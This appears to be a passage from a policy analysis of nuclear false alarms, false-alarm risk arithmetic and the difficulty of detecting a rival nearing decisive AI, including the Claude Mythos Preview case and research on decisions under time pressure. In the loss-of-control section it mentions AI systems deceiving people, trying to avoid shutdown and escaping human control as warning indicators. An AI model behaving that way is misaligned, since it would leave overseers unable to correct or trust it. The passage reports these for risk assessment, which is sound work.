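Popular accounts have made the incident more dramatic than it was. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, but Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote on the fortieth anniversary (2019) that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the data somehow crossed into the live display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure. Early press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape. In *The 3 A.M.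 Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), William Burr calls this a distortion.

The best-known detail is Odom's 3 a.m. phone call to Brzezinski. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Burr dates the call to 9 November, and UPI (2019) reported that analysts saw the apparent attack on their screens at 3 a.m. that day.

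Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits Brzezinski's story better. That alarm began in the middle of the night and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls. The false displays showed 200 missiles and later 2,020. Gates retold the story years later and may have combined the two incidents.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

The errors began on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup war room's screen showed 9,000. The officers recognised this as a fault and took no action, though NORAD began to investigate.

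At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose to 200. NORAD told SAC that it had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. Brown set out these timings for Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

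Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the reported attacks differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, an airborne command post in the Pacific began preparing for take-off in response to the conference. It took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

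The fault was in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route, so its officers could not see the false numbers their computers were sending.

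On 6 June the error returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. A software change meant to catch the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference, but *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records that it did.

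NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and gave its officers a display of everything the computers sent out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews. The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre to prevent a repeat of the November incident. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before that incident but was turned down for lack of funds.

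### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is less well documented. Most accounts rely on Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, and on his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, who made the incident public in the 1990s.

Shortly after midnight, in a bunker south of Moscow, a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched an ICBM, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later said he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Soviet ground radars had not detected anything, but it was too early for them to do so. Petrov said he had to wait at least 15 minutes to be sure he was right. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had looked like rocket exhaust from the satellite's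 position.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though admirers call him the man who saved the world and some versions of the story describe him with his finger on a launch button. His superiors and the political leadership would have had to act on his report, and nothing published shows that the alarm reached the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no country would decide to launch on data from a single warning system.

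That was an official defence of a secret system, and outsiders cannot check it. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because his superiors would have had much less reason to wait if he had reported the attack as real. Less than a month earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with the United States were the worst they had been in years.

### A research rocket, January 1995

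On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets from the site, and on radar its climb resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. A single missile could have been meant to blind Russia's radars with a nuclear explosion high above them, as the start of a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

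The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

Pavel Podvig and other specialists doubt that the alarm was serious enough to bring Yeltsin within minutes of starting a nuclear war, as some retellings claim it did. There is no public evidence that Russia readied its missiles for launch. Some commentators at the time suspected Yeltsin of playing up the incident to distract from the war in Chechnya. Still, it is the only one of these four alarms known to have reached a head of state.

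### How much an alert should count

If attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate sensor will be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alert on a quiet day. Then:

*chance that an alert is real = ad ÷ [ad + (1 − a)f]*

Suppose an attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alert on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alerts. Of roughly 10,100 alerts, 99 would be real, or about 1 per cent.

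An alert is much more likely to be real if a second sensor confirms it, provided the two sensors' errors are independent. The second sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about ten of the 10,000 false alerts. When both sensors gave an alert, the chance of a real attack would be 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent. Under the earlier launch rule, that is barely enough for a president to launch if the country's submarines have a 90 per cent chance of retaliating.

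A crisis has much the same effect as a second sensor. If political tension had raised the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, a single alert would also mean a 91 per cent chance that the attack was real. The officers would have better reason to expect an attack, even though the sensor was no more accurate than before.

These figures are only illustrative, and the false-alert rate may be generous. The four threat assessment conferences took place within 18 months, or one every 137 days on average. At that rate of false alerts, and with the same calm background, the chance that any one of them concerned a real attack would have been about 1 in 700.

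The calculation for two sensors depends heavily on their false alerts being independent. The table shows how quickly confirmation loses value if whatever causes a false alert on the first sensor sometimes causes one on the second too.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alert | Chance of a real attack if both give an alert |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
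| 100% | 1% |

In November 1979 several command posts received the same false warning of an attack, but all their data came from NORAD's computers, so the warnings did not independently confirm one another. The five missiles reported to Petrov also amounted to only one piece of evidence, because the same optical effect produced all five reports. The same could happen in an AI race if several intelligence reports about a rival's progress relied on one mistaken source.

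The American two-sensor rule deals well with faults like these, but it would have helped much less with the Norwegian rocket, because officers could have misunderstood the rocket's purpose even if a satellite and a radar had both detected it correctly.

### Safeguards or luck

Officials who reviewed the American alarms were largely reassured. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the warning system had worked as designed and that people had been able to override the computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. They thought SAC was right to start the bombers' engines early, because the bombers might have only minutes to escape and would need further orders before attacking.

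Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was more critical in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated the incidents as "normal accidents", failures that complex systems will sometimes produce however careful their operators are. In his view, officials blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape and so avoided asking why one small error could spread so far through the system. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that strict safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November alarm. Ten weeks later the chip began to fail, a different fault that also put false attacks on screens at several command posts.

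In 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The documented reactions were bombers starting their engines and unarmed command planes taking off, which were a long way from a missile launch. Hart and Goldwater therefore had the better case on how close the forces came to launching missiles, even though the GAO's wording seems to contradict them.

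Sagan's argument is stronger when he points out that a false alarm could coincide with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Overlap with a test was quite possible, since a real Soviet test had caused a threat assessment conference in March 1980. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, similarly credits the relatively low tension of November 1979 with helping officers dismiss that month's false alarm.

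Suppose, in the base-rate example, that one sensor gives an alert and the other detects nothing, though it should have detected an attack by then. The chance of a real attack is about 1 in 10,000 in calm times and about 9 per cent in the crisis case. In 1979 and 1980, sensors that detected nothing showed that the alarms were false, but that evidence would have been less convincing if officers had already expected war.

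On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar in New Jersey falsely reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. According to Sagan, a test tape was running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the simulation with the real object. NORAD learned that the report was false only after the predicted impact time passed without an explosion. Nobody launched anything in response, which is some evidence that people can show restraint in a crisis, though it is much easier to wait out a report of one missile than a report of a thousand.

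Petrov's caution, his doubts about the equipment and the small number of missiles probably mattered more to the outcome in September 1983 than the political climate, which was also tense. The small size of the false attack was luck, but the Soviet Union had deliberately put an officer there to question the computer.

The American false alarms were caught mainly because of safeguards, as officers checked the sensors and correctly rejected the false data. These successes are weaker evidence about what would happen if a large, convincing false attack appeared during a crisis, and no known alarm has combined those conditions.

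Safeguards against false alarms can also make a real warning less effective. Brown worried that repeated mistakes would lead officers to ignore a real attack. Because there had been some confusion after officers rejected the June warning, Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled an attack that began while they were receiving stray data.

Odom concluded that the United States should depend less on warning. He wanted an outside commission to investigate the failures because he did not think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should review them alone. He also wanted forces and a command system that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of the country's choosing. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he contrasted this with responding in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

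### Estimating the risk

Several researchers have tried to estimate the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war, in which a leader launches because they mistakenly believe an attack is under way. The simplest model multiplies the number of serious false alarms a year by the chance that one reaches the president as an apparent attack, and then by the chance that the president launches. If there were three serious alarms a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the president and then a 10 per cent chance of leading to a launch, the annual risk would be 0.3 per cent. The risk over fifty years would be about 14 per cent.

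Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler built a fuller model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They used fault trees, which set out the combinations of failures that could lead to a launch, and assumed that false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate. Their estimates of the annual risk ran from about 1 in 100,000 to 7 in 100. The range is wide partly because it covers different assumptions about whether leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time or only during a crisis.

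The most important number in such a model is how often a leader would launch on a false alarm, which is also the hardest to estimate because no leader has ever done so. Most public data on alarms are American and several decades old, so the Russian half of the calculation is particularly uncertain. The assumption that alarms occur at random is also doubtful, since one chip caused three alarms in ten days.

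The absence of a war does not narrow the range much. The United States has had missile-warning radar for about 66 years. If the annual risk of a mistaken launch had been constant, that many years without one would rule out only a risk above about 4.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even this limit may be too low, because if a full-scale war had happened, there might be nobody left to calculate it.

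Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett widened the approach in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018). They described fourteen routes to nuclear war and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to it, as a first step towards estimating its total probability.

Such models can still help governments compare safety measures. In the simple version, halving either the number of serious false alarms or the chance that a president would launch on one halves the risk, whatever the other values are. A government can therefore compare two measures without knowing the total risk, as long as it can estimate how much each would change the factor it targets and neither makes another factor worse.

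## What would count as warning that a rival is near decisive AI

AI progress has no single moment comparable to a missile launch. A missile leaves the ground at a particular second, and governments have spent decades building sensors to detect the heat of its exhaust. An officer may misread a sensor, but whether a missile is in the air has a definite answer. A rival's AI systems improve with each round of training, mostly inside private buildings, and two analysts with the same facts may still disagree about how powerful those systems are.

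Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two countries could therefore enter a crisis each believing it was the stronger. Either might also have lost control of some of its own computers to a cyberattack without knowing.

### Signals a government could watch

Computing capacity is the easiest signal to observe. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja point out in AI Frontiers that the data centres used for the most advanced AI contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are too large and hot to put underground easily. They also take a long time to build, so a rival could learn of a new site well before anyone trained a model there. But a data centre shows only what a country could train. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025),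 imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and mistakenly conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service.

Better methods can also produce a strong model without much new hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a harder case, in which a small amount of extra training makes an existing model dangerous. A government watching for new data centres might then get no warning.

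Energy use is a later signal, because a data centre draws most of its power only once it is running. A sudden rise might mean that a large training run has begun, or that millions of people have started using a new chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only serve consumers, but electricity readings cannot do this. A company's power use might hardly change if it moved its chips from serving customers to running AI systems as researchers, which is probably the change a rival would most want to know about.

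Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, and a foreign government can test a released model for itself. But the company usually decides when to publish its scores, and they become uninformative once models approach the maximum. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks because failure would show that they could not greatly speed up AI research. By 2026 its recent models had passed the thresholds on nearly all of these tasks, so the results could no longer rule out that possibility. High scores do not prove that a model can greatly speed up research, either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out choosing which research ideas to pursue. A model can also do well on a test but save its users little time at work.

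The paper therefore proposes measuring how much of the research is done by AI. A company could track how its researchers spend their time, or how much of its research budget goes to computing instead of salaries. This signal is the closest to an intelligence explosion, but it arrives late, since a high figure might mean the explosion had already begun. It is also mostly private. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers and how a company divides its computing power, but the paper recommends that companies report several of the other figures to their own governments in confidence, so a foreign rival would not receive them.

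Even a company with all the figures may not know how to interpret them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published measurements of AI's role in its research without proposing a level that would trigger limits. A foreign government has little basis for judging how much automation is too much if the company itself has not decided.

An unreleased model may be stronger than anything the public has seen, and outsiders might not know it exists. Silence from a leading company is hard to interpret, because the company may be hiding a breakthrough or may have had a training run go badly.

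Espionage could reveal such a model early, since a spy might obtain internal test results or the model itself. But, as Arnold argues, a company that discovers the spy cannot easily tell whether a rival wanted to monitor its progress or steal its methods. Each country also has a reason to plant false information that makes its AI look weaker, since this could protect it from sabotage. He thinks China currently has the easier task because American companies have poor security, although Chinese companies help foreign analysts by publishing many of their models.

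*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage, largely requires AI companies' security to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what the companies are doing.

A government with good intelligence would still have to judge what it meant. Oscar Delaney writes in his essay for IAPS that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore receive accurate intelligence about American progress and still not think that progress mattered.

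A rival's chips and buildings give early warning, but they could have many explanations. Evidence that AI has taken over the rival's research would be much more specific, but it would come late and from inside a company.

### Acting on nothing, or missing the real thing

A government that relies on such evidence can attack a project that was never a threat (a false positive) or fail to notice one that was (a false negative). Arnold argues that MAIM makes both errors likely, because it requires each country to observe the other's progress and neither can do so reliably. American companies alone run at least a dozen advanced projects, some spread over several sites. A breakthrough at any of them might come too quickly for a foreign intelligence service to confirm.

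He expects fear of a false negative to outweigh fear of a false positive. This could set off a spiral like the one Schelling described, in which a country with a harmless project might strike first merely to protect it.

The same trade-off affects missile warning, but an officer who waits out a false alarm learns within half an hour that nothing has landed. A false alarm about AI may never be revealed so clearly. If a government destroys a harmless project, it also destroys the best evidence that the project was harmless, and its leaders may go on believing that they prevented a catastrophe and so be no more careful the next time.

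Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war but attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a reasonable reply, but a policy of sabotage makes each mistake more harmful. They hope states can limit the damage by starting with minor sabotage and escalating only if the rival carries on. That would help after a false alarm, at least if the victim recognised the first attack as a limited warning.

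### Red lines that nobody can see

A government could make its threat clearer by announcing a red line that would trigger it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets three conditions for a useful red line: a rival must not be able to reach the feared outcome without crossing it, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is.

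Hendrycks favours drawing the line at fully automated AI research, for example by thousands of AI systems working without people. He expects such research to take months to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to detect and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. Software companies already have good reasons to use autonomous AI, and that ordinary use might be only a short step from a decisive weapon.

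A rival could also approach the line so gradually that no single step justified an attack, a tactic called "salami slicing". Suppose the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision, 26 per cent in August 2026, rose to 40, then 60, then 85 per cent. An attack at 60 per cent would be hard to justify to anyone who had accepted 59 per cent.

Setting the threshold earlier, at a model that can automate research, creates other difficulties. Developers rarely train a model for that purpose alone, since general improvements in programming also make a model better at AI research. They cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they often improve it considerably after the main training run. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

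Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because without inspections a government cannot detect violations, and so cannot credibly threaten to punish them. The government could threaten something else its rival values, such as ordinary data centres or even targets unrelated to AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

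In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most forecasts give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the work. They also reject the idea that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it must be, but no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. However, Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would not work.

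IAPS gives a similar example. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member state will shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would.

These examples show that an ambiguous threat can deter, but in each of them the violation is easy to see. A national blackout is obvious, and radar can track an aircraft. A vague threshold matters less if both sides can observe how far things have gone. In an AI race, the follower may not know how far the leader has gone, and the leader may doubt that the follower would find out. Ambiguity could still make a cautious leader slow down, but it would not help the follower decide when to act.

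Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at things that are easier to count, such as factories that make advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. This would reduce both kinds of mistake, because if a treaty or an open threat prohibited large data centres themselves, an inspector would not have to guess what each was for. Countries would also have to give up many harmless uses of AI. Abecassis accepts this because he wants to stop the most advanced AI from being developed at all, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep its development slow enough for rivals to monitor.

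### What extra months can do

A government with several months can look for new evidence, while the officers who caught the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 could use only the sensors they already had. The government can order more satellite photographs, buy access to a rival's released models and test them, recruit a source inside a company, or ask the other government for an explanation. It can also check whether the rival's next models arrive sooner or improve more than the previous trend would suggest, as they should if the rival has automated its research.

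How much this helps depends on the quality of the evidence. Let λ be how many times more likely a month's evidence would be if the threat were real than if it were not. If each month's evidence is independent of the rest, then:

*odds after n months = starting odds × λⁿ*

Suppose a government starts out 20 per cent sure that its rival is close to a decisive advantage, or odds of 1 to 4. In the slow case of the earlier calculation, it had to be 60 per cent sure before attacking. If each month's evidence is twice as likely if the threat is real as if it is not, the odds reach 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, after three months. If the evidence is only 1.1 times as likely, passing 60 per cent takes nineteen months. If it is equally likely either way, the government stays 20 per cent sure however long it waits.

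| How strongly each month's evidence favours a real threat (λ) | Belief after three months | Time to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 3 months |
| 1.1 | 25% | 19 months |
| 1 | 20% | never |

Many of the available signals probably belong near the bottom of the table. For example, a country would build a new data centre for a bid for dominance, but also for a profitable cloud business. Successful deception lowers λ further.

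In the fast case, the government needed to be only about 17 per cent sure before attacking. If it was already 20 per cent sure, it might attack without waiting for more evidence. A government is therefore least likely to use its extra time for checking when it most fears a sudden takeoff.

### Deciding beforehand what would count

To detect threats that develop gradually, intelligence agencies during the Cold War listed events that might come before an attack, such as troop movements or a build-up of equipment, and watched for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt this "indications and warning" method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The report concerns people losing control of an AI system, which is a different danger from a rival country pulling ahead.

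The method separates an indicator, something that would be worrying if it happened, from an indication, evidence that it has happened. IST lists seven indicators, including deception and attempts by an AI system to avoid being shut down, and defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 3 includes repeated incidents that follow a consistent pattern in AI systems already in use, and level 4 includes three or more indicators appearing together. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system and it is causing large-scale harm.

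A government could write a similar list for a rival's progress. Its analysts would have to say in advance which combination of signals would worry them, so they would find it harder to ignore a slow build-up or to panic over one impressive test result. But IST's levels depend heavily on public incidents and published experiments, and a rival's most important project might produce neither.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their scale has limits. Dangerous behaviour could take a form that nobody has listed, the systems concerned may already be in wide use by level 4, and AI may act faster than people can respond. They do not say which level the world has reached.

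### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amazon, Apple, Google and other large companies could use it to repair their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

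A foreign government could soon be fairly sure that Claude Mythos Preview was a capable hacker. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model and published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-protected target.

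It was harder to tell how far ahead the model was. Some security experts were sceptical, and one, Bruce Schneier, called the affair a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) attributed part of the confusion to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and to several of the tests being too easy to separate the best models.

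Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90 per cent range of three to thirteen months. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

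For a rival government, hacking ability mattered less than whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development. A worrying graph in Anthropic's technical report on the model showed the company's overall measure of AI ability rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the change. *Over eight months of progress in two* discussed whether this was the start of a faster trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi reported a calmer reading by Ramez Naam, who thought Anthropic had merely caught up with OpenAI and narrowly passed it. Another analyst, Ryan Greenblatt, questioned whether that comparison meant much.

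Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. It interviewed the researchers responsible, who said they had made the main advances without much help from AI. It withheld the details as commercially sensitive. Staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the speed of overall progress, because researchers still needed computing power to test their ideas. Several early reports that the model had made a major discovery by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

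This is probably the most sobering part of the case for anyone hoping to give warning from outside. Anthropic had access to the model, the staff and the research records, and still said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. A foreign government had a published graph showing acceleration and an American company's assurance, which the government could not check.

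Observers also interpreted Anthropic's decision to withhold the model in different ways. Anthropic presented it as a safety measure. Li Yan, of a state-affiliated research institute in Beijing, described it in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) as an attempt to preserve American leadership through an "exclusive AI club". Chinese commentators translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* mostly accepted Anthropic's account of the model's abilities, but one thought withholding it was a pricing strategy, and another warned that outsiders would find it harder to learn how the best AI worked if companies stopped releasing it. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC were worried because China used much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws, but its companies were excluded from the repair programme.

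By August, Chinese officials saw the model as a potential cyber weapon, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. That concern was sensible even if the model was nowhere near decisive. Li concluded that China needed its own advanced AI, and he did not suggest sabotage.

The size of the lead gave some reason for worry. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones, and a British government assessment that AI's hacking ability was doubling every four months, down from eight. A seven-month lead would make the leader's models about 1.8 times as capable at hacking at the old rate, and about 3.4 times as capable at the new one.

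A government that had waited until June would have learned that Claude Mythos 5, the next model in the series, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. That is weak evidence against a runaway acceleration. But a new model's effect on research shows up only in later models, so this kind of check always comes at least one model late.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urged policymakers to treat Mythos Preview as a sign of possible loss of control as well as a hacking tool. A foreign government would have reason to care about both, since an American system that escaped human control could harm other countries even if the United States did not want to dominate them.

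Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Epoch AI published its assessment 107 days after that first use. This is about three and a half months, close to the four months that the earlier examples allowed a government to notice and judge a rival's progress. In the fast case, where AI reached vastly superhuman ability in four months, the assessment would have arrived about two weeks before AI reached that level. The timing also depended on Anthropic announcing the model, which a company secretly seeking dominance would not do.

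## How people decide when they believe time is short

People may respond differently to a possible threat if they think time is running out. The evidence comes from simulated missile attacks that last minutes, a real nuclear crisis that lasted days, and exercises about AI races that would last months. Very little of it compares people who had a deadline with people who had none, so it shows how people behave under time pressure better than it shows how much that pressure changes their decisions.

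### Fifteen minutes as president

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's launch codes, is the closest researchers have come to watching a president decide whether to launch on warning. Political scientist Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed it with Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and the disarmament group Global Zero. Between September and December 2021, they ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They also interviewed the participants and later archived the transcripts in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025).

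Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, described his own turn in the Guardian. A siren interrupts a quiet day in the Oval Office, and an officer takes the participant to an underground situation room. Sensors have detected 299 Russian missiles, probably aimed at American ICBM silos, and staff expect about two million American deaths. A general on a screen points out a clock, which has 12 minutes and 44 seconds left when Borger first looks at it.

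A military aide then lays out three possible strikes on Russia. The smallest, against missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, would kill 5 to 15 million people. A full-scale attack on Russia's nuclear forces would kill 10 to 25 million. The largest strike, which also targets Russia's leaders and war industries, would kill 30 to 45 million.

Two-thirds of participants launched, even when they had been warned that the alarm might be false, according to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner. In December 2021, Kütt told Borger that most people had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. Kütt's account sounds more lopsided, but he gave it while the study was still under way, and the two may also have counted differently, since some responses fall between launching and refusing. Borger himself rejected all three strike options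 and ordered retaliation only after the first missiles had landed, which proved the attack was real.

The public summaries do not give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how reliable the two-thirds figure is. Its margin of error would be about 17 percentage points with 30 participants and about 9 with 100.

Borger had chosen to ride out the attack. But the general had told him that if he did not decide before the clock reached zero, the country would lose all its ICBMs. That deadline applied only to the ICBMs, but in the simulation it felt like a deadline for the whole decision. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thought some picked an option just to get the experience over with.

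Global Zero, which helped pay for the simulation, wanted to draw attention to the dangers of US nuclear policy, as its *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* explains. The sirens, the raised voices and the aide who asks how the president will face the country may be realistic, but they also make it harder to wait. The participants were students and policy professionals, not presidents, but this may matter less than it seems, because the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills.

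More seriously, the published descriptions mention no comparison group that had an hour or a day to decide. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the countdown from the effect of offering three strike options.

### What the president can choose from

Weiner tested the effect of the list of options separately in a survey experiment. More people chose not to launch when the survey listed that as an option than when it offered only strikes of different sizes, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. The additional people who chose not to launch would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that these people wanted to hold back but, without that option, did not think to reject the whole list. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*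 that when the list did not include restraint, most people chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy about it.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, and his colleagues found a related effect in a larger study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). They asked 2,957 American adults to read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran. The United States would eventually win, but in most versions of the article it would lose between 100 and 40,000 more troops. Participants could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike. About half were told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the rest were told it would kill 2 million. Participants then chose again with both strikes among the options.

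| Strike first offered | Support for a nuclear strike at first | Support with both strikes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

In the second group, 169 people who had preferred to continue the ground war switched to the smaller strike. Several explained that 100,000 deaths now seemed like a bargain or a reasonable balance. Offering the first group the larger strike as well hardly changed the total, so adding a terrible option does not always make a less severe one more attractive.

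Participants in this study faced no deadline and no risk of losing missiles. The results show that people's preferences about nuclear weapons can be unstable even when they have time to think. A deadline would probably make the list of options more influential, because a president would have less time to ask who wrote it and what they left out, but the study did not test this.

Weiner argued in a lecture reported by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025) that emotion and intuition play the largest part in such decisions, and that a president may form a preference on the spot. Slovic and Lin (2020) warn that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons, although they work well for many everyday dangers.

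Laboratory research suggests that the effect of time pressure on risk-taking depends on the odds. *Risky behavior in virtual reality* cites earlier findings that time pressure led people to take more risks when they were likely to lose and fewer when they were unlikely to lose. The implication for a president is unclear, because launching and waiting are both risky.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) compared nuclear crisis games with and without a deadline and found very different behaviour, but the players were AI models. The games with a deadline also used different scenarios and gave victory to whichever side held more territory at the end. The deadline therefore changed which strategies made sense as well as how much time the players had.

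### Six days in October 1962

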